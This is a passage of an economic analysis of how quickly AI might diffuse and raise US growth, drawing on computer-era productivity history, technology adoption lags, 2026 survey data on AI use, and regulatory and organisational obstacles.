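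The second explanation starts from the small amount of computing in the economy. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) opens its list of common explanations with the view that computers were not "everywhere" in an economically important sense, because they were a small part of national output and of the capital stock. Another explanation on the list is that official price indexes for computers fell too fast, which would make real purchases look larger than they were. The small share is a good explanation of why computers had done little by 1987. But as David objected, it does not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed, and that collapse probably had causes unrelated to computers. The economist Robert Gordon took the second explanation further, arguing that the IT revolution was mostly over after raising growth for about a decade. The 2010s support Gordon on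 timing. The size of the boost was ordinary, however, since Syverson estimates that earlier general purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

David's explanation fits the late 1990s acceleration and the slow payoff inside firms, and it is strongest when combined with the fact that computers were a small share of the economy. Companies needed years to accumulate enough equipment to affect national productivity, and then more years to reorganise around it. These delays don't mean that computers were useless in the meantime, or that the eventual boost had to be large or permanent.

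The quality-adjusted price of computers fell by 20 percent or more a year for several decades, yet IT capital still earned only a small share of national income in 2012. That small share may be the most important part of this history for AI. Falling prices kept the total effect of computers modest even as computing power grew enormously, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI. Those who expect fast diffusion can reply that highly capable AI would take over most cognitive work, which earns a far larger share of national income than computers ever did, and that people would spend the savings on more of what AI produces.

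The share of the gain that arrived within ten years would then depend on how soon firms reorganised. If firms need five to seven years to get the full benefit, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample, a firm that began redesigning its work as soon as highly capable AI arrived would get most of the gain within the ten years. A firm that waited until the fifth year would still be paying for the redesign at the end of them.

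## How long technologies take to spread, and whether the lags are shrinking

Large American firms needed five to seven years to get the full benefit of their computers. The benefit to the whole economy also depended on how soon other firms started using them. Economists have measured how dozens of technologies spread, and people who expect AI to take decades to spread often start from the averages in that research.

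### The adoption curve

In the 1950s the economist Zvi Griliches studied how quickly farmers in the American Midwest switched to hybrid corn. The share of land they planted with it rose slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes two kinds of explanation for this S shape. One is that people learn from earlier users, so each adopter makes the next more likely. The other is that firms differ in size and skills, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. Most office workers have already heard of AI, so it should spread very fast if ignorance is the main obstacle. But more publicity will not speed adoption if firms are waiting for AI to be worth the cost of reorganising.

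The usual formula for the curve is the logistic:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, t0 is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the speed. The share reaches 10 percent of the ceiling when exp(−b(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / b years before t0, and it reaches 90 percent the same number of years after t0. The time between the two is 2 × ln 9 / b, or about 4.4 / b. If a technology takes thirty years to go from 10 to 90 percent, b is about 0.15.

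This speed matters for the 4 percent threshold because a technology adds to growth only while its use is rising. Suppose that highly capable AI arrives when firms producing a tenth of output are ready to use it, that all firms eventually adopt it, and that the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. The last column below shows how much full adoption would have to raise output for growth to average 4 percent over the first ten years.

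| Years from 10% to 90% | b | Share using AI after ten years | Gain from full adoption needed for 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 90% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 50% | 57% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 32% | 105% |

If AI takes thirty years to spread, it would eventually have to double output for the first decade to reach the threshold. If it takes ten years, a 28 percent gain would be enough. So a fast diffusion world is possible even with slow adoption if the gains are big enough, as they would be if highly capable AI multiplied output several times over. The calculation overstates early gains because it assumes each firm gets its whole gain on the day it adopts.

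The logistic curve describes only the number of adopters over time. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following this curve once the data include how heavily each adopter uses them. For example, a household counts as an adopter of electricity once it wires its house for lighting, but its use grows as it buys a refrigerator, a washing machine and an air conditioner.

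### From invention to arrival in each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the most cited average lag, estimating that countries adopted technologies 45 years after their invention on average. Its data, such as tonnes of shipping and numbers of telephones, cover 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

Comin and Hobijn had to infer when each technology reached a country, because the data often begin long after it arrived. In their model, use of a technology grows steeply just after it arrives and then more steadily, so a country where use is still climbing steeply must have started recently. In a draft of the same article, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. An American inventor had patented a steamboat in 1788, so the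 American lag was 25 years.

An adoption lag here is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not the time until most people use it or it raises productivity. The 45-year average also includes many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted technologies much sooner than the rest. People who quote 45 years as the time AI will need to transform the American economy are therefore misusing the figure.

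Comin and Hobijn's draft gives an average adoption lag of 47 years and a median of 35, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explain 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries explain only 18 percent. On average, the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this held equally before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot go on forever. Personal computers, which their data date to 1973, took under 15 years to reach half the countries. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years a decade, a 15-year lag for inventions of 1973 would fall to zero for inventions of about 2008.

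*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2017) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Late arrival shifts the curve of use over time to the right, and light use shifts it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average lag between invention and arrival was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles to 6 for the internet. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in intensity widened, and on average non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. In the paper's model, these two trends together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

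The same could happen with AI, since a technology can reach everyone and still do much more for some than for others. It is less clear whether heavy use now takes longer to develop than it once did. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) infers from earlier work by Comin and Mestieri that technologies now reach countries sooner but may take longer to spread widely within them. The 2017 estimates cannot show such a slowdown in rich countries, because they measure intensity of use relative to the Western average.

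Fink and colleagues added solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile phone network to the same data. The average lag was 41 years. In advanced economies, the lag shrank by about 0.7 percent for each later year of invention. Their trend line gives a lag of about 26 years for a technology invented in 1882 and about 10 for one invented in 2019, though it explains only a fifth of the variation. They also report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. But only two technologies in their sample, 3G and 4G, date from after 2000. Their lags were 7 and 2 years, so the 15-year figure probably includes older technologies.

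The lag that all these economists measure is already over for AI in the United States, because Americans developed much of the technology and have been using it for years. The remaining question is how a technology spreads within a rich country, and *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering it. The researchers identified phrases for new technologies in patents, job postings and companies' calls with investors, then tracked the jobs connected with them. Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56 percent of the most economically important technologies. Hiring then spread to other places, but took around 50 years to disperse fully. Employers at first hired mainly highly skilled people and later hired more people with less skill, while the most skilled jobs stayed near the pioneering places for decades.

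The 50-year figure must project a trend beyond the data, because online job postings have existed for far less time than that. It also measures where people work with a technology, not who benefits from it. An accountant in Nebraska can subscribe to an AI service that engineers in California maintain. The slow spread of skilled jobs would matter more if firms needed local specialists to reorganise around AI, as factories needed engineers who understood electric drive.

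### AI, computers and the internet at the same age

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares AI with earlier general purpose technologies by measuring time from what it calls the first usable product of each. Those products are the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo (1896), the first mass-market personal computers (1977), the commercial internet (1995) and GPT-2 (2019), an early text generator from OpenAI. Esposito and Zhang both work at the AI company micro1, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

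By their count, the wait from breakthrough to product fell from 14 years for electricity to six for computers and six for AI, whose breakthrough they date to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. This trend depends heavily on counting electricity's wait from Niagara. If the count starts instead with the first factory to run on Edison's power, electricity's wait was about a year, and the waits have not shortened.

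The comparison of use at work is more informative.

| Share of US workers using it at work | About year 5 | About year 7 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (from 1977) | no figure | 25% | 46% |
| Internet (from 1995) | 26% | 42% | no figure |
| Generative AI (from 2019) | 33% | 45% | not yet reached |

Esposito and Zhang attribute the computer and internet figures to US government surveys and the AI figures to a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The internet series is suspicious because it rises from 16 percent in 1997 to 26 percent in 2000, jumps to 42 percent in 2001 and is still at 42 percent in 2003. A change in the question or in the people surveyed could produce that pattern. If use had kept rising at its earlier pace of about 3 points a year, it would have been near 33 percent at year seven, well behind AI. The AI figures look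 sounder, since a Gallup survey that found 40 percent of employees using AI at work in 2025 falls between them.

All these surveys count anyone who uses the technology, however rarely. Esposito and Zhang also observe that 24 percent of US employers used AI by October 2026, close to the 25 percent of workers who used computers in 1984. But a firm can count as a user when one team uses AI, so the two percentages are not really comparable.

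Early figures also don't reveal the ceiling, the share of people who will eventually use a technology. Fitting a logistic curve to workers' computer use in 1984 and 1993 with a ceiling of 100 percent gives a spread of 42 years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, and predicts that 71 percent of workers would use computers in 2003. A ceiling of 60 percent gives a spread of 26 years and predicts 57 percent. The actual figure was 56 percent, but both curves fitted the data equally well in 1993. For generative AI, the rise from 33 to 45 percent in about two years implies a spread of 17 years if everyone will eventually use it and 10 years if only 60 percent will. Quick adoption may partly mean that a technology is approaching a low ceiling.

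### Where the clock starts

A technology's measured lag depends on the starting date, and studies choose different ones. Comin and Mestieri date the internet to 1983, while Esposito and Zhang date it to 1995. Fink and colleagues measure solar power's lag from a 1954 laboratory cell, which gives 56 years, but measure 4G's from its commercial launch, which gives 2 years. Choices like these explain part of the difference between slow old technologies and quick new ones.

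AI's spread could plausibly be dated from AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in 2019 or ChatGPT, the first chatbot with a mass audience, in late 2022. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) effectively count from ChatGPT when they write, in the AI developer Anthropic's *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Counted from GPT-2, AI has spread roughly as fast as the internet.

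The three dates correspond to the microprocessor of 1971, the first mass-market computers of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 45 percent of workers, and how long computers took to reach the productivity boom that began around 1995.

| Clock starts at | AI: years to 45% of workers | Computers: years to 46% | Computers: years to the boom | Equivalent date for AI |
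|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet / microprocessor | 13.5 | 22 | 24 | 2036 |
| GPT-2 / first mass-market PCs | 7.2 | 16 | 18 | 2037 |
| ChatGPT / IBM PC | 3.5 | 12 | 14 | 2036 |

Dating AI's start to ChatGPT in 2022 rather than AlexNet in 2012 makes AI seem to be spreading 3.4 times as fast as computers instead of 1.6 times. It hardly changes the forecast date of an AI productivity boom, provided that AI and computers are measured from the same stage, because the stages came at similar intervals for both technologies. Two forecasters who mix stages could use the same history and differ by twenty years without noticing why. The computer productivity boom came 24 years after the microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM PC. Adding 24 years to the launch of ChatGPT gives 2046, and adding 14 years to AlexNet gives 2026.

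The dates in the last column assume that AI takes as long to pay off as computers did. If the payoff sped up by the same proportion as adoption, the boom would start in 2027 or 2028 from any of the three starting points. Firms would then have to reorganise two or three times faster than they did around computers, which is much harder to believe than a rapid rise in the number of people using a chatbot.

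Slow diffusion is measured from yet another date, when AI becomes highly capable. If that happened in 2030 and AI otherwise followed the computer schedule, the boom would begin about seven years into the ten-year window, though a boom the size of the 1995 one would probably still count as slow diffusion. By then, firms would have been practising on weaker systems for over a decade. If highly capable AI made that practice obsolete, for instance because firms had organised themselves around people checking AI's work, the lag might start again.

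### What the record leaves out

These averages leave out technologies that never spread. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes the S-curve as the pattern of successful innovations. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, which would exclude supersonic airliners, and assume that their sample represents all the technologies of the period. Because failures are left out, the averages understate the average wait for a new technology whose fate is unknown.

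Generative AI as a whole has already spread too far to fail in that way, since nearly half of American workers use it. Particular uses could still fail, even if the systems worked well. Patients might refuse treatment from an AI doctor, or courts might bar AI from certain decisions. Such refusals and bans would make a slow diffusion world more likely, but we can't estimate how common they are from a record that includes only successful technologies.

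Among recent technologies, the data also overrepresent those that spread quickly. If a technology from the 1990s will take sixty years to reach most countries, its lag can't be measured yet, whereas the short lag of mobile phone networks already has been. This makes lags seem to shrink faster than they do. Fink and colleagues did include solar power and electric cars, which spread slowly. Their lags of 56 and 37 years are longer than those of most technologies from the late nineteenth century onwards. Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, in some cases because the data began too late. The decline in lags is probably real, since it appears in both centuries and across different kinds of technology, but its size is uncertain.

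Few of these technologies resemble AI in scope. Forecasters can learn little about a general purpose technology from heart surgery or 4G, and Esposito and Zhang's chart includes only three precedents for AI. Economists cannot cleanly separate the internet's effect on productivity from that of the computers it ran on, so the three are closer to two independent cases. If each new general purpose technology had only an even chance of taking decades to raise productivity, two in a row would still be that slow a quarter of the time.

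Highly capable AI might plan a firm's reorganisation, which electricity and computers could not do. Until such AI exists, the closest test is whether today's weaker systems are already shortening the delay between a firm's first use of AI and its first measurable gain.

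## How far AI has spread by late 2026

In the second half of 2026, about a quarter of American businesses and two fifths of American workers used AI. Most of these workers used it for a small part of the working week, and AI had barely affected national figures for productivity and jobs. Today's systems are not highly capable AI as defined here, so the ten-year test has not begun. But how firms respond to them is the best available evidence of how quickly firms would reorganise around more capable systems.

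### Counting users

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks. In the latest results, reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026), 25.0 percent had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 18 percent around the turn of the year, according to the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues 2026). If every firm eventually adopts AI, a logistic curve through these two readings rises from 10 to 90 percent in about ten years. At that pace, a 28 percent gain in output would be enough for fast diffusion. But these shares include any use of AI, and a firm that only tries a chatbot gains little.

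Firms are also adopting AI sooner than they expected. According to the news site TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis checked businesses' six-month forecasts of their own AI use in the Census survey against what they later reported. In the third quarter of 2023 their forecasts implied a rise of more than 25 percent in the share of firms using AI, but the actual rise was 14 percent. By late 2025 their forecasts were nearly right, and the latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months before. Starting to use AI has evidently become easier than managers expected.

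The main source on workers is Bick, Blandin and Deming's recurring national survey. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of employed respondents had used generative AI for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives 45.2 percent for May and 40.7 percent for November 2025. Each round has roughly 4,400 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce the fall of almost five points since May. The mix of respondents may have changed, summer holidays may have reduced use, or use may have levelled off. Whatever the cause, AI's small lead over the internet at the same point after its introduction is less certain than it looked in May.

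Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). A separate study by Gallup and two partner organisations found that 28 percent used it at least weekly (Chalfant 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Together, the results suggest that nearly half of the people who use AI at work do so less than once a week.

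### A quarter of firms or 69 percent

Some surveys find far more businesses using AI than the Census Bureau does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with central banks. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, the same months in which the Census Bureau found 18 percent, so timing does not explain the gap.

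| Source | When | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all firms equal | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | Use in any business function |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Use in any business function |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 69% | An executive reports that the firm uses AI |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | A respondent reports regular use in at least one function |
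| Ramp | September 2026 | 55.9% | The firm paid for an AI product that month |

Part of the 51-point gap with the executive survey comes from how a survey weights firms. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each, of which 18 use AI, and 10 firms with 200 workers each, of which 4 use AI. Only 22 percent of firms use AI, but they employ 34 percent of workers. Bonney and colleagues found a similar difference in real data, and weighting by employment closes 14 points of the gap. The weighted figure is the better guide to how much of the economy AI could affect, because large firms produce more.

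The wording of the survey question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees reporting AI use rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026. The next ten points took eight months, so most of the earlier jump must have come from the new wording. In October 2026, after an executive order, the questionnaire began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0 percent reading probably comes from the questionnaire with the new term, and it is only 0.4 points above the previous one, so the change does not seem to have confused many respondents.

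The two surveys also have different respondents. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, so they knew of at least one user at their firm. The person who fills in a Census form may not know whether colleagues use AI, and the Census question covers only the past two weeks.

The other two sources in the table cover unusual sets of firms. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payment software, sees only its own customers' payments. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses Ramp's data to conclude that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, a broader claim than such a sample supports. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey, 36 percent of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Census survey is the best one for following change over time, as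 long as readings from before November 2025 are not compared with later ones.

### How much of the working week

According to the Harvard tracker, workers spent 5.3 percent of all work hours using generative AI in August 2026, which saved them 2.1 percent of work hours. If users work average hours, the average user spends about 13 percent of their work time using AI, or about five hours of a forty-hour week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

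If workers turned all the time they saved into extra output, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI. That is roughly half a percentage point a year over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. Raising growth from 2 to 4 percent through time savings would require AI to save another 2 percent of work hours every year, about as much as it has saved so far. The true effect could be larger or smaller. The estimate relies on workers' own reports and leaves out work that people could not have done without AI, and some workers may spend the saved time on longer breaks.

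The time savings are also unevenly spread. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Nine percent of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all hours saved. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly.

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which ones AI helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But only 40 percent of occupations, and less than 3 percent of tasks, have at least half of workers using it, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). When some people use AI for a task and others doing the same task do not, AI's abilities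 cannot be the only obstacle. Use could therefore grow a great deal without better AI, unless the others have good reasons not to use it, as some probably do. Clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would predict, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy and compliance rules may be part of the reason.

Few firms have seen results from AI. Of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment over the past three years, and 89 percent reported none on sales per employee. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found American executives more positive, but their firms' measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains they perceived. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports data from the economist Torsten Slok showing that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies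 outside the seven biggest technology firms.

### National productivity and jobs

The broadest review of the national evidence is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They completed most of the analysis in June 2026 and judge that AI has had small effects on total productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Effects on jobs look small and mixed. But they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still to come.

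Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, checked whether productivity was rising faster in the industries where AI should help most, which included information, finance, and professional and business services. Output per hour grew faster in these industries, but it had done so before, and the gap between them and less exposed industries had stayed fairly steady.

AI has changed investment much more than productivity. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of national output. This spending counts towards output whether or not anyone uses the computers productively, although much of the equipment is imported, which offsets part of the effect. A construction boom could therefore bring output growth closer to 4 percent while most firms work as before.

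The data-centre boom complicates the job figures. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but they also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Announced cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Such announcements can overstate AI's effect, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or understate it, since a company may simply stop hiring. Goldman also modelled the net effect and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. At that rate, AI would remove fewer than one job in a thousand each year.

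### Signs of faster change

AI companies' revenue is the clearest evidence that buyers see value. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. That equals roughly 0.3 percent of US output, which Goldman's figures imply is about $33 trillion, though some of the revenue comes from customers abroad. Paying for AI is a firmer sign of use than a survey answer, but it does not prove that the buyer gained. One executive in Peck's article had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it.

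AI has changed software more than any other industry. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, and Peck finds little dispute that it has altered how software engineers work. Appel and colleagues found that in August 2025, 77 percent of the business use they sampled through Anthropic's programming interface was automated, meaning that the system completed tasks with little human involvement. But the consultant Brian Elliott told Peck that AI had made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with it. Software firms face unusually few obstacles to using AI because their work is already digital and they can test the results quickly, so hospitals and building firms may change much more slowly.

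The evidence on young workers is the most disputed. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026) in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. A gap that large would mean firms are already changing whom they hire when AI can do junior work.

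Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, by contrast, found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than one or two percent.

Both results could be right. The Danish data end in 2024 and mostly describe people who already had jobs, whereas the Stanford result concerns young people. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI reduces hiring of the young more than it causes layoffs. But the Stanford result has weaknesses. Technology companies cut back after heavy pandemic hiring just as AI tools were spreading, and the two causes are hard to separate. Bick and colleagues also argue that exposure measures built from records of chatbot conversations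 are probably inaccurate, and they name 2026 work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues among the studies that use them.

New firms might reorganise faster than old ones, because they have no routines to abandon. Esposito and Zhang show that firms started in 1978 or later held 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. They also cite recent studies in which business formation rose 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI can help with starting a company. But those studies count applications and registrations, many of which never lead to hiring. Payroll records up to early 2026 show no extra job creation in exposed industries.

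### Slow path or early dip

Weak productivity figures are consistent with two paths. On the slow path, firms add AI to existing routines and the gains stay small for many years. On the other, known as the productivity J-curve, productivity appears to dip at first because the figures don't count the work firms put into reorganising, and fast growth follows. Some measures should differ between the two paths even before productivity rises.

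| Measure | Slow path | Early dip before a fast rise | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms and workers using AI | Rises, perhaps to a low ceiling | Rises | No |
| National productivity growth | Stays near its trend | Stays near or below its trend, then jumps | Only after the jump |
| Spending on data centres and chips | High, then falls back | High and still rising | No |
| Layoffs and total employment | Small changes | Small changes at first | No |
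| Share of work hours saved | Creeps up | Rises by a point or two every year | Yes |
| Firms' spending on reorganisation | Modest | Large and growing quickly | Yes, but few data exist |
| Early reorganisers compared with rivals | Little difference | Clear lead within a few years | Yes |
| Productivity gap between exposed and other industries | Steady | Widens | Only if it widens |
| AI companies' revenue | Growth slows while revenue is a small share of output | Keeps multiplying | Yes, within a few years |

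The number of users doesn't show which path AI is on. Computers reached about half of American workers, yet output growth rose above 4 percent only for a few years at a time and never averaged that much over a decade. Investment doesn't show this either, because it reflects what companies expect to sell, and they can be wrong. Calm national job figures are evidence against a sudden change, but they would look much the same whether a gradual change ended up large or small. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent.

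Hours saved are a more useful measure, because a technology cannot raise output much while it is used in only 5 percent of working hours. The share of working hours spent using AI fell from 6.3 percent in May to 5.3 percent in August, and the share saved fell from 2.2 to 2.1 percent. Because this is only one round of data, it is weak evidence for slow diffusion. A rise in the share of hours saved to 4 percent by late 2027 would be evidence for fast diffusion.

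Reorganisation itself would be a more direct sign. To hide an extra percentage point of growth each year for three years, annual uncounted investment would have to end up about $1 trillion higher, or 3 percent of US output. That is more than the increase in spending on AI hardware since 2022, and much of it would go on staff time, training and consultants. Companies would notice spending on that scale, so they could report it in a survey even though accountants do not record it as investment. The existing evidence is anecdotal and mixed. The co-head of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that companies were bringing it a wave of work on AI, though the firm benefits if clients believe this. Slok says that companies outside the technology sector are pulling back.

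The best test would compare firms that have redesigned their work around AI with similar firms that have only bought subscriptions. American factories gained soon after they electrified, long before the national figures rose. If AI helps firms as much, those that have redesigned their work should already be pulling ahead of their rivals. Averages for all large companies, such as Slok's, would hide a few such firms. If the comparison found no lead even among the firms that had changed most, the early-dip explanation would become hard to defend.

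Soto and colleagues suggest that a widening productivity gap between industries could be early evidence of gains from AI, and there would be little reason to expect one if AI were spreading slowly. A steady gap is much weaker evidence of slow diffusion, because if AI at first lowers measured productivity, the most exposed industries would also be doing the most uncounted reorganising, which would hold down their figures.

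AI companies' revenue will become a stronger test of slow diffusion as it grows. If it doubled every year from 0.3 percent of US output, it would pass 2 percent in about three years, and the next doubling would add more than 2 percent of output in one year. Total output would then have to grow noticeably faster unless buyers cut other spending by nearly as much. Slow diffusion therefore requires either that revenue growth slows markedly by about 2030 or that AI mostly replaces things firms already pay for.

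Executives' forecasts can also be checked within a few years. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years. American executives expected 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. If the economy otherwise grew by 2 percent a year, that gain would leave growth well below the threshold. But American firms have recently adopted AI faster than they predicted, so their forecasts of its effects may also be too low.

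## What would hold back highly capable AI in the wider economy

American firms have gained little from AI so far, partly because today's systems cannot do most cognitive work reliably. Highly capable AI could do so by definition, but safety rules, the work of reorganising firms, equipment shortages and tasks that still need people could each slow the economy's response. Those who expect fast diffusion have a counterargument to each.

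### Safety testing, liability and regulation

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They give the example of a tool that Epic, a hospital software maker, built to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. This input revealed which patients in the test data had sepsis, but in a real hospital it came too late to help.

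Developers struggle to find errors like this without trying a system on real cases, and hospitals will not let them experiment freely on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but each round had to be safe enough for public roads, so the process took more than two decades. Regulators often require such caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

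An AI as reliable as a doctor would still need testing to prove it. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without such a mistake. For a common decision, a large hospital group could probably collect these cases within months by running the AI alongside its doctors. But if the harm takes five years to appear, as with a missed slow-growing cancer, testing takes at least five years, half of the ten-year window, however capable the AI is.

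Hospitals also have to settle who is liable when the AI is wrong. They could have a doctor approve every decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such review either removes most of the benefit or becomes a formality.

In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives radiology as a case where a forecast of rapid replacement failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan knows of no skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. The example is weaker evidence about highly capable AI, because the systems Hinton had in mind read scans, while radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients.

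Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reply that governments struggle to hold back such a valuable technology. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the restrictions. Erdil and Besiroglu expect people to get around limits on AI similarly, partly because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of training a system. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year.

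The English bans are a better guide to export controls than to rules about using AI at home. An AI doctor needs a licence, an insurer and willing patients, none of which can be smuggled in. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but they ask whether it could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. Slow diffusion requires it to work for only ten years. Even so, most office work needs no licence, so strict rules in medicine and law would probably not keep economic growth below 4 percent on their own.

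### Reorganising firms

Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to learn it through use in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, while privacy rules limit how much of this knowledge developers can pool. They also argue that although a company can release an AI service to everyone on the same day over existing networks, people still need time to change their routines and learn what the service gets wrong.

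In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI and its risks, suggested that systems might train on games, code and simulations and then carry their skills over to messy real jobs. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would be strong evidence against a speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations of work.

Highly capable AI would largely pass this test. If it does most cognitive work as well as people, it must also learn an unfamiliar office's habits about as well as a new employee, who usually needs months. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to the job. It also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's idea that Google could one day run a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgment and unwritten knowledge. A firm with a hundred similar branches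 might then need to teach its AI only once.

These replies considerably weaken the argument from unwritten knowledge, but decisions that people have to make would still slow adoption. Managers would have to open their files to the AI, renegotiate contracts and decide who loses their job, and the law may require them to give staff notice.

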